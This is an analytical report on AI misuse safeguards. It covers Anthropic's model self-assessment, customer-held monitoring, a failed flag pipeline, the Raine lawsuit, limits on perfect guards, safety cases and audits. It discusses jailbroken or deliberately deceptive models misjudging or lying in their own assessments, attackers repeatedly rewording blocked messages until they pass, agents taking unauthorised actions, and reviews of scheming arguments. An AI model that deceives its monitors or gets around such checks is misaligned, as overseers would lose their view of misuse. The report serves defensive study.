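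A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for banning people automatically. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the day's flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team.

Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments, then trained Claude to imitate them. This training penalised errors only in the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't learn to reproduce the harmful conversation before it. A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward assessments that had the right format, identified the harm correctly and gave a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

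Self-assessment depends heavily on the model's ability. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. A deployer with a small, cheap main model would probably gain little from it. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing category hardly fell. This is an advantage over a probe trained for one kind of harm, because misuse often takes forms that nobody has listed.

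Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams. It has also recorded agents taking actions their users hadn't authorised. These findings are good evidence that the method adds something to the older classifiers, but they don't show how much misuse went undetected by every method.

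Administrators can also add a note to the assessment instruction saying that a customer has permission to look for flaws in specific software. Claude then stops flagging work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else. This could spare honest security engineers many repeated flags.

### Can a misled model judge the conversation that misled it?

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment relies on the model that may just have been fooled. If an attacker has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, Claude may still believe it when assessing itself. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't already persuaded it.

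The objection is sound, but it applies to only some misuse. A scammer who asks for a script to message thousands of phone numbers may not have deceived Claude. Claude might help because the single task looks ordinary, then notice the fraud when it has to consider the whole conversation. Claude may also have refused the request, in which case no successful deception carries over. Anthropic also trained Claude specifically to give assessments, which is a different task from being helpful.

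The 78% figure doesn't show how well the method handles successful jailbreaks. If these made up a tenth of the conversations the stronger classifier flagged, self-assessment could miss every one of them, catch 87% of the rest and still score 78% overall. A fairer test would report the detection rate separately for conversations in which an attack succeeded.

凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The reported explanation is that attackers can see which message was blocked and keep changing it until it passes. Silent flags don't give them this information. But some of the remaining successes may have come from the weakness that O'Shei describes, and the two percentages aren't enough to separate the causes.

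凤凰网 mentions two further limits of self-assessment. Claude learned its assessments from another model, so it probably shares that model's blind spots. A model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment. Self-assessment therefore works best alongside a classifier that makes different mistakes. O'Shei recommends combining it with fixed limits that apply whatever the model says, such as the retailer's $100 cap on refunds.

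### Customers who keep no data

Reviewing conversations across days and accounts requires storing them, which some customers don't allow. Under zero data retention, the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. Many regulated companies want this because strict rules govern who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required organisations with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and discarding it at once isn't enough. Some of the misuse involved thieves using customers' stolen login details, which gives those customers their own reason to want the monitoring.

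Many customers found the rule hard to accept, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the new system was ready. The public beta opened in November. Customers store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can retrieve it and investigate. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to the technology news site The Stack.

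This largely settles who holds the data, but as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. A large bank already has people who investigate employees' suspicious activity, but a small company may have nobody to read its Safety Cases, which would then provide no protection.

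The arrangement is also weaker when a company's own managers misuse the model, because the alert goes to the company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores a serious flag. Anthropic also doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers, so a false alarm at one bank won't automatically help prevent the same mistake at another. The new system is still a clear improvement on checking each request alone, which was the only monitoring possible when nobody kept the data.

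### Flags that nobody received

Sometimes the process fails immediately after detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's classifiers from blocking contractors' conversations. The setting also turned off logging. The system neither recorded the classifiers' flags nor sent them to a reviewer, and the only way to find flagged content later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

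Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period, which produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378 red-teaming transcripts. A sample of 30 turned up nothing, but as many as 35 or so of the 378 could plausibly still contain a problem. This matters because Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. Reading all 378 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 63 hours.

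A deployer can guard against this kind of failure by sending a harmless test message that should trigger a flag, then checking that the flag reaches the reviewer's screen. The retailer could do this every day and after every software update. A sudden fall in the number of flags is also worth investigating, since it may mean the logging has stopped.

### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because it put continued use of the product ahead of Adam's safety. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful advice and discouraged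 him from confiding in his parents.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors dating back to several years before he first used it. It called his death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). These are the two sides' positions in their filings, not a court's findings. OpenAI has since faced many other suits on a range of subjects. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in October 2026.

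The 377 flags and the 100 referrals to help could both be accurate. The dispute is largely about what OpenAI should have done once its systems had flagged the danger, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have settled that. Ending the conversation, as the complaint says OpenAI should have done, can leave a person in crisis without support. Repeating a helpline number may achieve little after the first few times. A trained person could judge the whole history and try to reach the user or someone close to them, but only if the provider has hired such people and decided when they may intervene. We can't know from the number of flags whether any of this would have saved Raine.

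The volume of messages about self-harm makes human review difficult. At the 0.04% rate that OpenAI's researchers found in 2022, a service with a billion prompts a day would receive 400,000 containing self-harm content, and reading each for two minutes would take almost 1,700 eight-hour shifts. A provider is unlikely to review them all, but it could send reviewers only the accounts where the flags continue for days or become more serious. A classifier that judges each message separately can't identify those accounts.

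Reviewing those accounts means storing and reading some of people's most private conversations. A provider also has to decide when it would contact a parent or the emergency services, knowing that some users will stop talking about their feelings if they expect a call. It should make these decisions with advice from clinicians before the first flag arrives. The retailer faces a smaller version of the same problem. If its staff work only on weekdays, its chatbot should immediately give a helpline number to a customer who mentions wanting to die, because nobody will read a weekend flag until Monday.

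## What can be promised about a guardrail, and how can an auditor check it?

A supplier can promise perfect enforcement of some simple rules, such as a ban on listed phrases or a cap on refunds. For rules about what a text means or what it will cause, a supplier can honestly promise only an error rate on stated traffic and against a stated kind of attacker. An auditor can check that promise only with access to both the messages the guardrail flagged and those it let through.

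### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and then blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and always give the right answer about whether the policy forbids it.

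Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to classify a text. They can run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces that text. The search must end, since the model can produce every text. They then give the prompt and the text to the guard, which classifies the text correctly. The search and the guard together therefore form an algorithm that decides the policy.

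A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can scan the text once and look for them, but a ban on programs that would ever delete the customer database is undecidable. Given any program P, we can write a new program that simulates P and then deletes the database if P finishes. The ban covers the new program exactly when P finishes, so we could use a perfect guard to determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it.

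If a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If there were only finitely many errors, a developer could list them as exceptions and have a perfect guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard can avoid misses by blocking more, but it will then block infinitely many permitted texts. These limits also apply when the guard is a language model, because it is also a program.

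### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't imply that guardrails make many mistakes in practice. Suppose that more than 99.9% of a chatbot's replies come from some finite list, however long. A guard that passes the permitted replies on the list and blocks everything else would let no forbidden reply through and would wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of replies. Such a guard exists for every policy, though there is no general method of building it when the policy is undecidable. Amer and colleagues therefore say that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate.

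Real applications also limit the length of a reply, so the number of possible replies is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 tokens, and nobody could list the right verdict for each. The theorem doesn't rule out a quicker method for a particular policy, but Amer and colleagues cite other research showing that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, a fast filter need not exist even where a perfect one does.

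The theorem also assumes an exact definition of which texts the policy forbids. Most safety policies use words like "harmful", which careful people apply differently, so a deployer will probably face disagreements about the policy long before undecidability becomes a problem. The theorem's main practical use is to rule out certain guarantees. For example, if a contract requires that a chatbot never give instructions that would cause harm, no supplier can guarantee compliance by inspecting replies unless the guardrail also blocks much that the contract permits.

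A low average error rate doesn't limit the damage from attackers, who choose their inputs. If attackers make a share α of all requests, get forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least

α × σ × λ

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents per request, or $500,000 per million requests, even if the guardrail never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

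### Exact limits on actions

A monitor that checks a program's actions can be perfect even where a check of the program's text can't. It can stop the program when it tries to delete the database, without having to work out from the text whether it ever will. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if someone has specified the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. It never interrupts a program that hasn't attempted a listed action.

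The retailer's $100 cap on refunds meets these conditions if the refund tool is the chatbot's only way to pay anyone. The retailer can then promise that the chatbot will never pay more than $100 in any one refund without staff approval. An auditor can confirm this by reading the code for the cap and checking that the chatbot has no other route to the payment system.

That promise covers less than a customer or a manager might assume. It doesn't cover repeated smaller refunds. The retailer also can't make the same kind of promise about never paying dishonest claims, because paying a dishonest claim is the same action as paying an honest one.

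The advantage also disappears when the harm is in the text an action delivers. If the chatbot emails a supplier a program file, sending the email is an ordinary action, so the monitor would have to determine from the program's text whether it is harmful. A monitor on the supplier's computer could block the program's harmful actions, but the retailer doesn't control that computer.

### Writing a claim that someone can check

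Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state which errors are acceptable, at what rate, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the errors. The table uses invented figures to apply this to the retailer's check on customers' personal data.

| Part of the claim | The retailer's wording | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 12 of the rules on personal data | The retailer could otherwise loosen the rules and report fewer misses |
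| Traffic | All chats in October, in English and Spanish, on the website and in the app | A rate from short English chats may not hold for the rest |
| Misses | At most 10% of replies that break the policy reach the customer | A count of blocked replies doesn't reveal how many got through |
| False alarms | At most 0.2% of permitted replies | A guardrail that blocks everything never misses |
| Adversary | A person with a customer account, 40 hours and no access to the classifier's scores | Ordinary customers don't search for weaknesses |
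| Review | Two named employees examine reported errors within one working day and can suspend the chatbot | Someone needs the time and authority to fix a fault |

The retailer should also separate what it has proved from what it has measured and what it only expects. It can come close to proving that the refund cap holds. It measured the 10% miss rate in October, and it only expects that the guardrail will handle next year's attacks.

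A guardrail could meet every promise in the table and still make people less safe. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking can withhold a warning or a remedy, so a deployer can't assume that every extra block makes people safer. They raise this as a possibility without reporting a case, but the safeguard that interrupted an engineer's one-line security fix came close to being one. An auditor should therefore check how accurately the classifier applies the policy, whether the policy is sensible, and what a sample of blocked users were trying to do.

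### What an auditor needs to see

The auditor first needs the policy and thresholds in force on each day, with a dated record of changes to them, to the classifier and to the main model. Without that history, the auditor might test November's settings and draw conclusions about October. If the classifier is hosted, the retailer should also record the version that produced each verdict, where the supplier provides it.

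Flagged messages are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be badly misleading on their own. Two retailers might each show an auditor 100 flagged messages, 90 of them harmful. If one retailer received 100 harmful messages that month and the other received 1,000, the first caught 90% of them and the second only 9%. The two sets of flagged messages could still look alike, because the harmful messages that each retailer missed are in its unflagged traffic.

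Miss rates that high occur in published tests. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open guardrail models on 13 public collections. On average, the models missed 46% to 59% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, gpt-oss-safeguard would, at its average rates, flag 57, and 51 of those flags (89%) would be right. An auditor who read only the flagged items might think the model worked well, because the 49 harmful items it missed would not be among them.

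A random sample of unflagged traffic is rarely enough. From its sample of 2,000 low-scoring messages, the retailer could estimate only that the guardrail's detection rate was between 19% and 67%. The auditor can get a narrower estimate by sending the live application harmful test messages that the retailer hasn't seen. If the guardrail catches 180 of 200, its detection rate on messages of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. How well this estimate applies to real traffic depends on how closely the test messages resemble it, so the random sample is still needed to find kinds of harm that the auditor didn't think of.

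Even an accurate classifier stops nothing when traffic goes around it or when it isn't running. Roughly,

share of harm stopped = share of traffic checked × share of checks completed × detection rate

Suppose 10% of the retailer's chats come through an old version of its app that has no guardrail, and 3% of checks time out and let the message through. A classifier with a 90% detection rate then stops 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90, or 79%, of harmful messages. That figure is an average, and attackers could avoid the guardrail entirely by always using the old app.

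The auditor needs a list of every route to the main model, along with records of outages, timeouts, staff overrides and periods when someone switched the guardrail off. When a software setting stopped Anthropic's classifiers from blocking contractors' chats, testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed the problem. The auditor should test the complete application against the adversary named in the claim.

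An outside auditor may not know which records to ask for. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* includes pre-release evaluations in its map of current safeguards, because their results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), listed by GovAI, argues that embedded assessments can examine more deeply and flexibly the risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Unchecked routes and switched-off filters are risks of this kind.

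### Estimating accuracy without reading the messages

Some customers forbid anyone to read their messages, so an auditor can't label a sample. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested a partial solution, in which a separate correctness model receives a message and the guardrail's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. No person sees the message. The method also needs no access to the guardrail's internals, so it could work on a supplier's closed product.

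The correctness model learns from public examples with known labels. To simulate a move to unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues trained it on 12 of the 13 collections and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The simplest alternative is to assume that every verdict is right, which has the same accuracy as the guardrail itself.

| Guardrail model | Verdicts that were right | Verdicts that the best correctness model judged correctly |
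|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion parameters | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 69% | 83% |

The best results came from GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model given instructions and ten labelled examples. When a guardrail can output only "safe" or "unsafe", judging its verdict wrong is the same as classifying the message the other way. GPT-5.4 was therefore in effect a second, more accurate guardrail, and the table mostly shows how much more accurate it was. The model can reveal a weak guardrail's errors, but an auditor still needs evidence about GPT-5.4's own errors on that customer's traffic.

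The method was better at judging individual verdicts than at judging a guardrail overall. Faulkner and colleagues had smaller correctness models score each verdict and kept only the highest-scoring ones. The three guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of all items, but the best correctness model for each guardrail could select 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. A deployer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a stronger classifier.

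The scores themselves were unreliable. Even in the best case, a model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so an average score of 90% might mean a true accuracy near 70%. Faulkner and colleagues warn against using the scores to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy, the number an auditor most wants. The methods also have a problem with ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless. With Granite Guardian, two of the three methods based on GPT-5.4 improved on the simple assumption in 11 of the 13 collections, but not in OpenOrca, the collection of harmless requests.

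Some customers don't let even a program read their messages for this purpose. For them, Faulkner and colleagues removed personal details, turned each message into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, and added random noise. With these strings, the correctness model did between half a percentage point worse and three points better than the simple assumption. At an error rate of 10%, it could keep 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two models'.

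If a customer has its own security staff, a simpler option is for them to label a random sample inside the customer's systems and give the auditor only the counts. The auditor then has to trust the labelling, but could check it by having the same staff label some test messages with known answers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as a goal and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power will be difficult.

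*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant raises the expected harm by less than some threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards.

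Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on how long it takes to get a new account, which a different team measures.

The next step converts hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues estimate annual risk as

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

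Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards work by delaying success. A person who needs answers to *r* requests, and can make *Q* a day, would take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, they reach the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. With 60 requests at two a day and 50 days of evasion, the total is 80 days instead of 30. The safeguards prevent a lot of harm if most people would give up between day 30 and day 80, and little if most would carry on. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, since some people would succeed anyway.

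Because someone may publish a universal jailbreak after launch, the developer keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold because attempts at this kind of harm take a long time, so a one-month deadline was soon enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, a problem they leave open.

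### A worked case for refund fraud

The retailer can make a much smaller safety case in the same way. Suppose it wants to claim that fraudulent refunds through the chatbot will cost less than $15,000 a year. All figures in this example are invented.

Testers spent 300 hours and found three ways to make the chatbot pay refunds it shouldn't, or one per 100 hours. If fraudsters spend 400 hours a year trying, they will find about four. Monitoring catches 20% of fraudulent refunds, so a fraudster gets five on average by the time staff notice. Staff then need two days to close the gap, during which the fraudster gets ten more a day. Each refund is at most $100. The expected loss is

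4 × (5 + 10 × 2) × $100 = $10,000 a year

This appears to support the claim with some margin. The table shows what happens when one premise at a time is worse than assumed.

| Premise | Assumed | Worse value | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team result | 3 methods in 300 hours | 8.8 methods, the top of the 95% interval | $29,000 |
| Fraudsters' effort | 400 hours a year | 4,000 hours | $100,000 |
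| Monitoring | Catches 20% of fraudulent refunds | Catches 2% | $28,000 |
| Response time | 2 days | 4 days, over a long weekend | $18,000 |

Any one of these changes would break the claim. The monitoring figure is doubtful because a trick that fools the guardrail may also fool the monitor, and the retailer probably measured the 20% on simpler frauds. The weakest premise, however, is the fraudsters' effort. The retailer can improve the other three premises by paying for more testing, planting fake frauds and rehearsing its response, but it can't test how many strangers will attack next year or whether one of them will share a working method online. In Clymer and colleagues' much larger case, the number of attempts and the time people will spend on them also come from expert judgment.

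A daily cap on the chatbot's total refunds would make the case depend less on this guess, because it limits each day's loss no matter how many people attack. But honest customers would have to wait for staff once fraudsters had used up the day's allowance.

A stated response time also needs a defined start and end. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. That time is counted from the instruction, while the retailer's two days run from when staff notice the fraud until they have fixed the weakness. An auditor should check that any quoted time covers all the steps that the argument relies on.

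### Reviewing the argument

A defeater is a reason why a safety case might fail. In the refund case, one defeater is that a single method might spread to hundreds of people. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater with its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. A reviewer can then examine why the developer dismissed a defeater, and reopen it if circumstances change. The paper also warns that developers can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The retailer's $10,000 figure would be an example, since it looks precise but rests on a guess.

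*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review. Google DeepMind had argued that its models couldn't yet scheme, or covertly work against their developers. The company listed several defeaters but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. It didn't analyse how much each claim mattered or how confident it needed to be in each one. The reviewers concluded that the remaining risk isn't acceptable while a case has defeaters that the developer hasn't dealt with, and that any left over should be residual doubts that have been assessed, communicated and accepted.

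They also recommend asking developers which parts of the case they consider weakest, ideally after the reviewers have formed their own view, since a developer's answer could distract them from a worse problem. If the retailer named its response time as the weakest premise, a reviewer who had already worked through the table would know to ask about the fraudsters.

### What current frameworks ask for

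The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for both safeguards and evidence about them. In its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" the effectiveness of their measures against systemic risk once these are in place, and accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. This principle doesn't set an error rate, so a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

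The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers include demanding information, getting access to models and recalling them.

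The safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on those models. As Ansari notes, the AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how the model is used afterwards. The chapter may cover the retailer's main model, but it does not cover the retailer's refund policy, its thresholds or the old app with no guardrail, although an auditor would find most of the retailer's problems in those areas.

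The Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does apply to deployers. According to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, it covers applications across sectors, including the use of language models and services bought from others. It suggests actions under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the retailer, installing a guardrail would be part of managing a risk, and finding out how often it fails would be part of measuring one. Because the actions are only suggestions, a deployer can install the guardrail without measuring its failure rate.

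ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. Because the standard covers management, a certificate can show that a company has procedures for handling risk, but not what share of harmful messages its guardrail catches.

Industry practice is moving slowly towards such numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate residual risk. These estimates account for each control, how well the controls work together and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

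### Requiring a filter and requiring evidence

A rule that every chatbot must have a content filter is easy to write and inspect, but a deployer can satisfy it with a filter that does almost nothing for users. OpenAI's moderation service would satisfy the rule, although it caught only 8 of Le Jeune and colleagues' 68 chatbot failures. Ansari rates the availability of a control's technology separately from how well the control withstands an adversary. Fifteen of the twenty controls in Ansari's taxonomy already have commercial technology in production, but Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

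Under a rule that requires evidence, the deployer would have to provide a claim like the retailer's, the test results behind it and the records an auditor needs to repeat the tests. The deployer could still use a permission or a spending cap where that works better than a classifier. Complying would also cost more. Three hundred hours of red-teaming is a minor expense for a bank but may cost a small shop more than it earns from its chatbot in a year.

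Lawmakers could reduce that burden by dividing the testing between suppliers and deployers. Suppliers would publish miss and false alarm rates for the common categories, by language and with the thresholds they used, since one set of tests can serve thousands of customers. Each deployer would test only what is specific to its application, such as its house rules, its tools and every route a message can take to the model. The amount of testing should depend on the possible harm, so a chatbot that only gives opening hours would need hardly any.

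## Do guardrails change what developers do, or do they create false assurance?

Guardrails have affected some major release decisions. In 2026, Anthropic released one model because it judged its safeguards good enough, and later held others back because it judged its classifiers inadequate. Researchers don't know whether guardrails make ordinary development teams more or less careful, because no published study appears to compare teams that use them with teams that don't. Interviews with developers contain some examples of false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports, but also many signs of caution.

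### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether guardrails change developers' behaviour by comparing teams before and after they adopt one, or similar teams with and without one. They could record how many hours each team spends on testing, what permissions it gives its application, when it decides to release and how many incidents follow. A simple comparison could mislead, because teams with the riskiest products have the most reason to add a guardrail and may have more incidents anyway. A large company could avoid this problem by giving the guardrail to a randomly chosen half of its teams first and to the rest a year later.

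Researchers could compare testing hours fairly easily, but serious incidents are harder to compare because they are rare. If 10% of teams without a guardrail and 5% of teams with one had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 870 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many teams building AI applications.

False assurance has to be measured differently, because a confident team may simply have a good guardrail. Researchers would have to compare what developers believe about the guardrail with what it does. Before testing its guardrail on 200 harmful messages, the retailer could easily ask each developer to predict how many the guardrail will catch. If the guesses average 180 and the guardrail catches 120, the team has overestimated the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The retailer could then watch whether the developers add tests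 or remove permissions once they know the result. If they do, their earlier confidence had probably kept them from taking other precautions.

The existing studies don't show whether guardrails change what developers do or create false assurance. They consist of interviews, surveys and suppliers' accounts of their own products, which describe what people do and believe but not what the same people would have done without a guardrail.

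### Microsoft's product teams in 2024

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to the company's products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Fewer than 3% (332) replied, and 182 of those went on to the questions about language models. Of the respondents, 44.2% had tried "extensive guardrails", and 41.3% had both tried them and found them at least somewhat useful. About one in 15 of those who had tried them thought they weren't useful.

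These figures describe guardrails in 2024 and are weak evidence about safety, because the category included checks on a reply's format and other fixed rules as well as content classifiers. A developer might value a format check because it stops the product from crashing.

Nahar and colleagues report from their interviews that guardrails made practitioners more confident in their systems overall. One interviewee saw no risk that generated content could disrupt the team's systems, because they thought the team had good guardrails, including filters for jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful content. The paper doesn't report how well this team's guardrails worked, so we can't tell whether the confidence was justified.

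An engineer on another team described three levels of guardrail: the model's trained refusals, an instruction to avoid legal and medical questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues call this a false sense of security, because they count only the filter as a real guardrail. That seems a little harsh, since trained refusals do stop some harmful replies and instructions can help too. Wu and Gong more than halved their agents' violations by adding the organisation's rules to the prompt. But the engineer would be wrong to treat the three levels as independent, since they may all miss the same messages.

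The same teams took other precautions. All the interviewees used canary releases, in which a company gives a new feature to a small group first and to everyone else only if it works well. Among survey respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing. Many interviewees still doubted the quality of their features after extensive evaluation. These developers did not rely on guardrails alone, although they might have tested more without them.

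### Newer studies of builders and users

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in use or on trial. Most of these agents had little freedom. 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Interviewed teams described releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and supervision is easier. When outside customers used an agent, it usually assisted an expert who made the final check.

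These teams were restricting their agents, which is the opposite of what the false-assurance argument predicts. But Pan and colleagues didn't compare teams with and without guardrails. They also recruited partly through their own professional networks and looked for successful deployments, so careful teams may be overrepresented. The ten-step figure may be out of date, because agents have become much more capable since 2025.

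*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 staff from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The participants worked for 17 organisations and used AI rather than building it. In almost every interview, they recommended having the model look up relevant documents before answering, which should reduce invented answers, but only one participant mentioned doing this. Almost all agreed that running models on their own organisation's computers would easily solve data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services.

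These safeguards aren't guardrail models, but the results suggest that developers who recommend a safeguard in a survey may not have it in place. Researchers should therefore ask what a team has running and, if possible, check. The gap may not be due to complacency, since participants said they lacked the data, resources or expertise for another popular suggestion, further training a model on security data.

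In one case, a guardrail clearly changed how people worked. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's use of its own detectors in InstructLab, an open-source project where anyone can propose training examples for a language model. A bot read each proposal and marked possible violations of the project's code of conduct. The software couldn't automatically accept a marked proposal until one of about ten reviewers had checked it. The bot read more than 1,200 proposals, and in about 100 of them (8.25%) it marked violations that reviewers confirmed.

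IBM's team says the bot significantly reduced manual oversight. Reviewers may have wasted less time on harmless proposals, or they may have stopped noticing harmful ones that the bot missed. DeLuca and colleagues don't give an overall miss rate or compare the reviewers' work before and after the bot arrived, so either is possible.

Other accounts by engineers focus on how well the software runs. *Designing and implementing LLM guardrails components in production environments* (2025) describes how one team rebuilt its guardrail as a set of small services, which made it faster and easier to maintain and extend. A faster guardrail is more likely to stay switched on, but speed doesn't show whether the guardrail made the application safer or changed how anyone tested it.

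### When a release depends on filters

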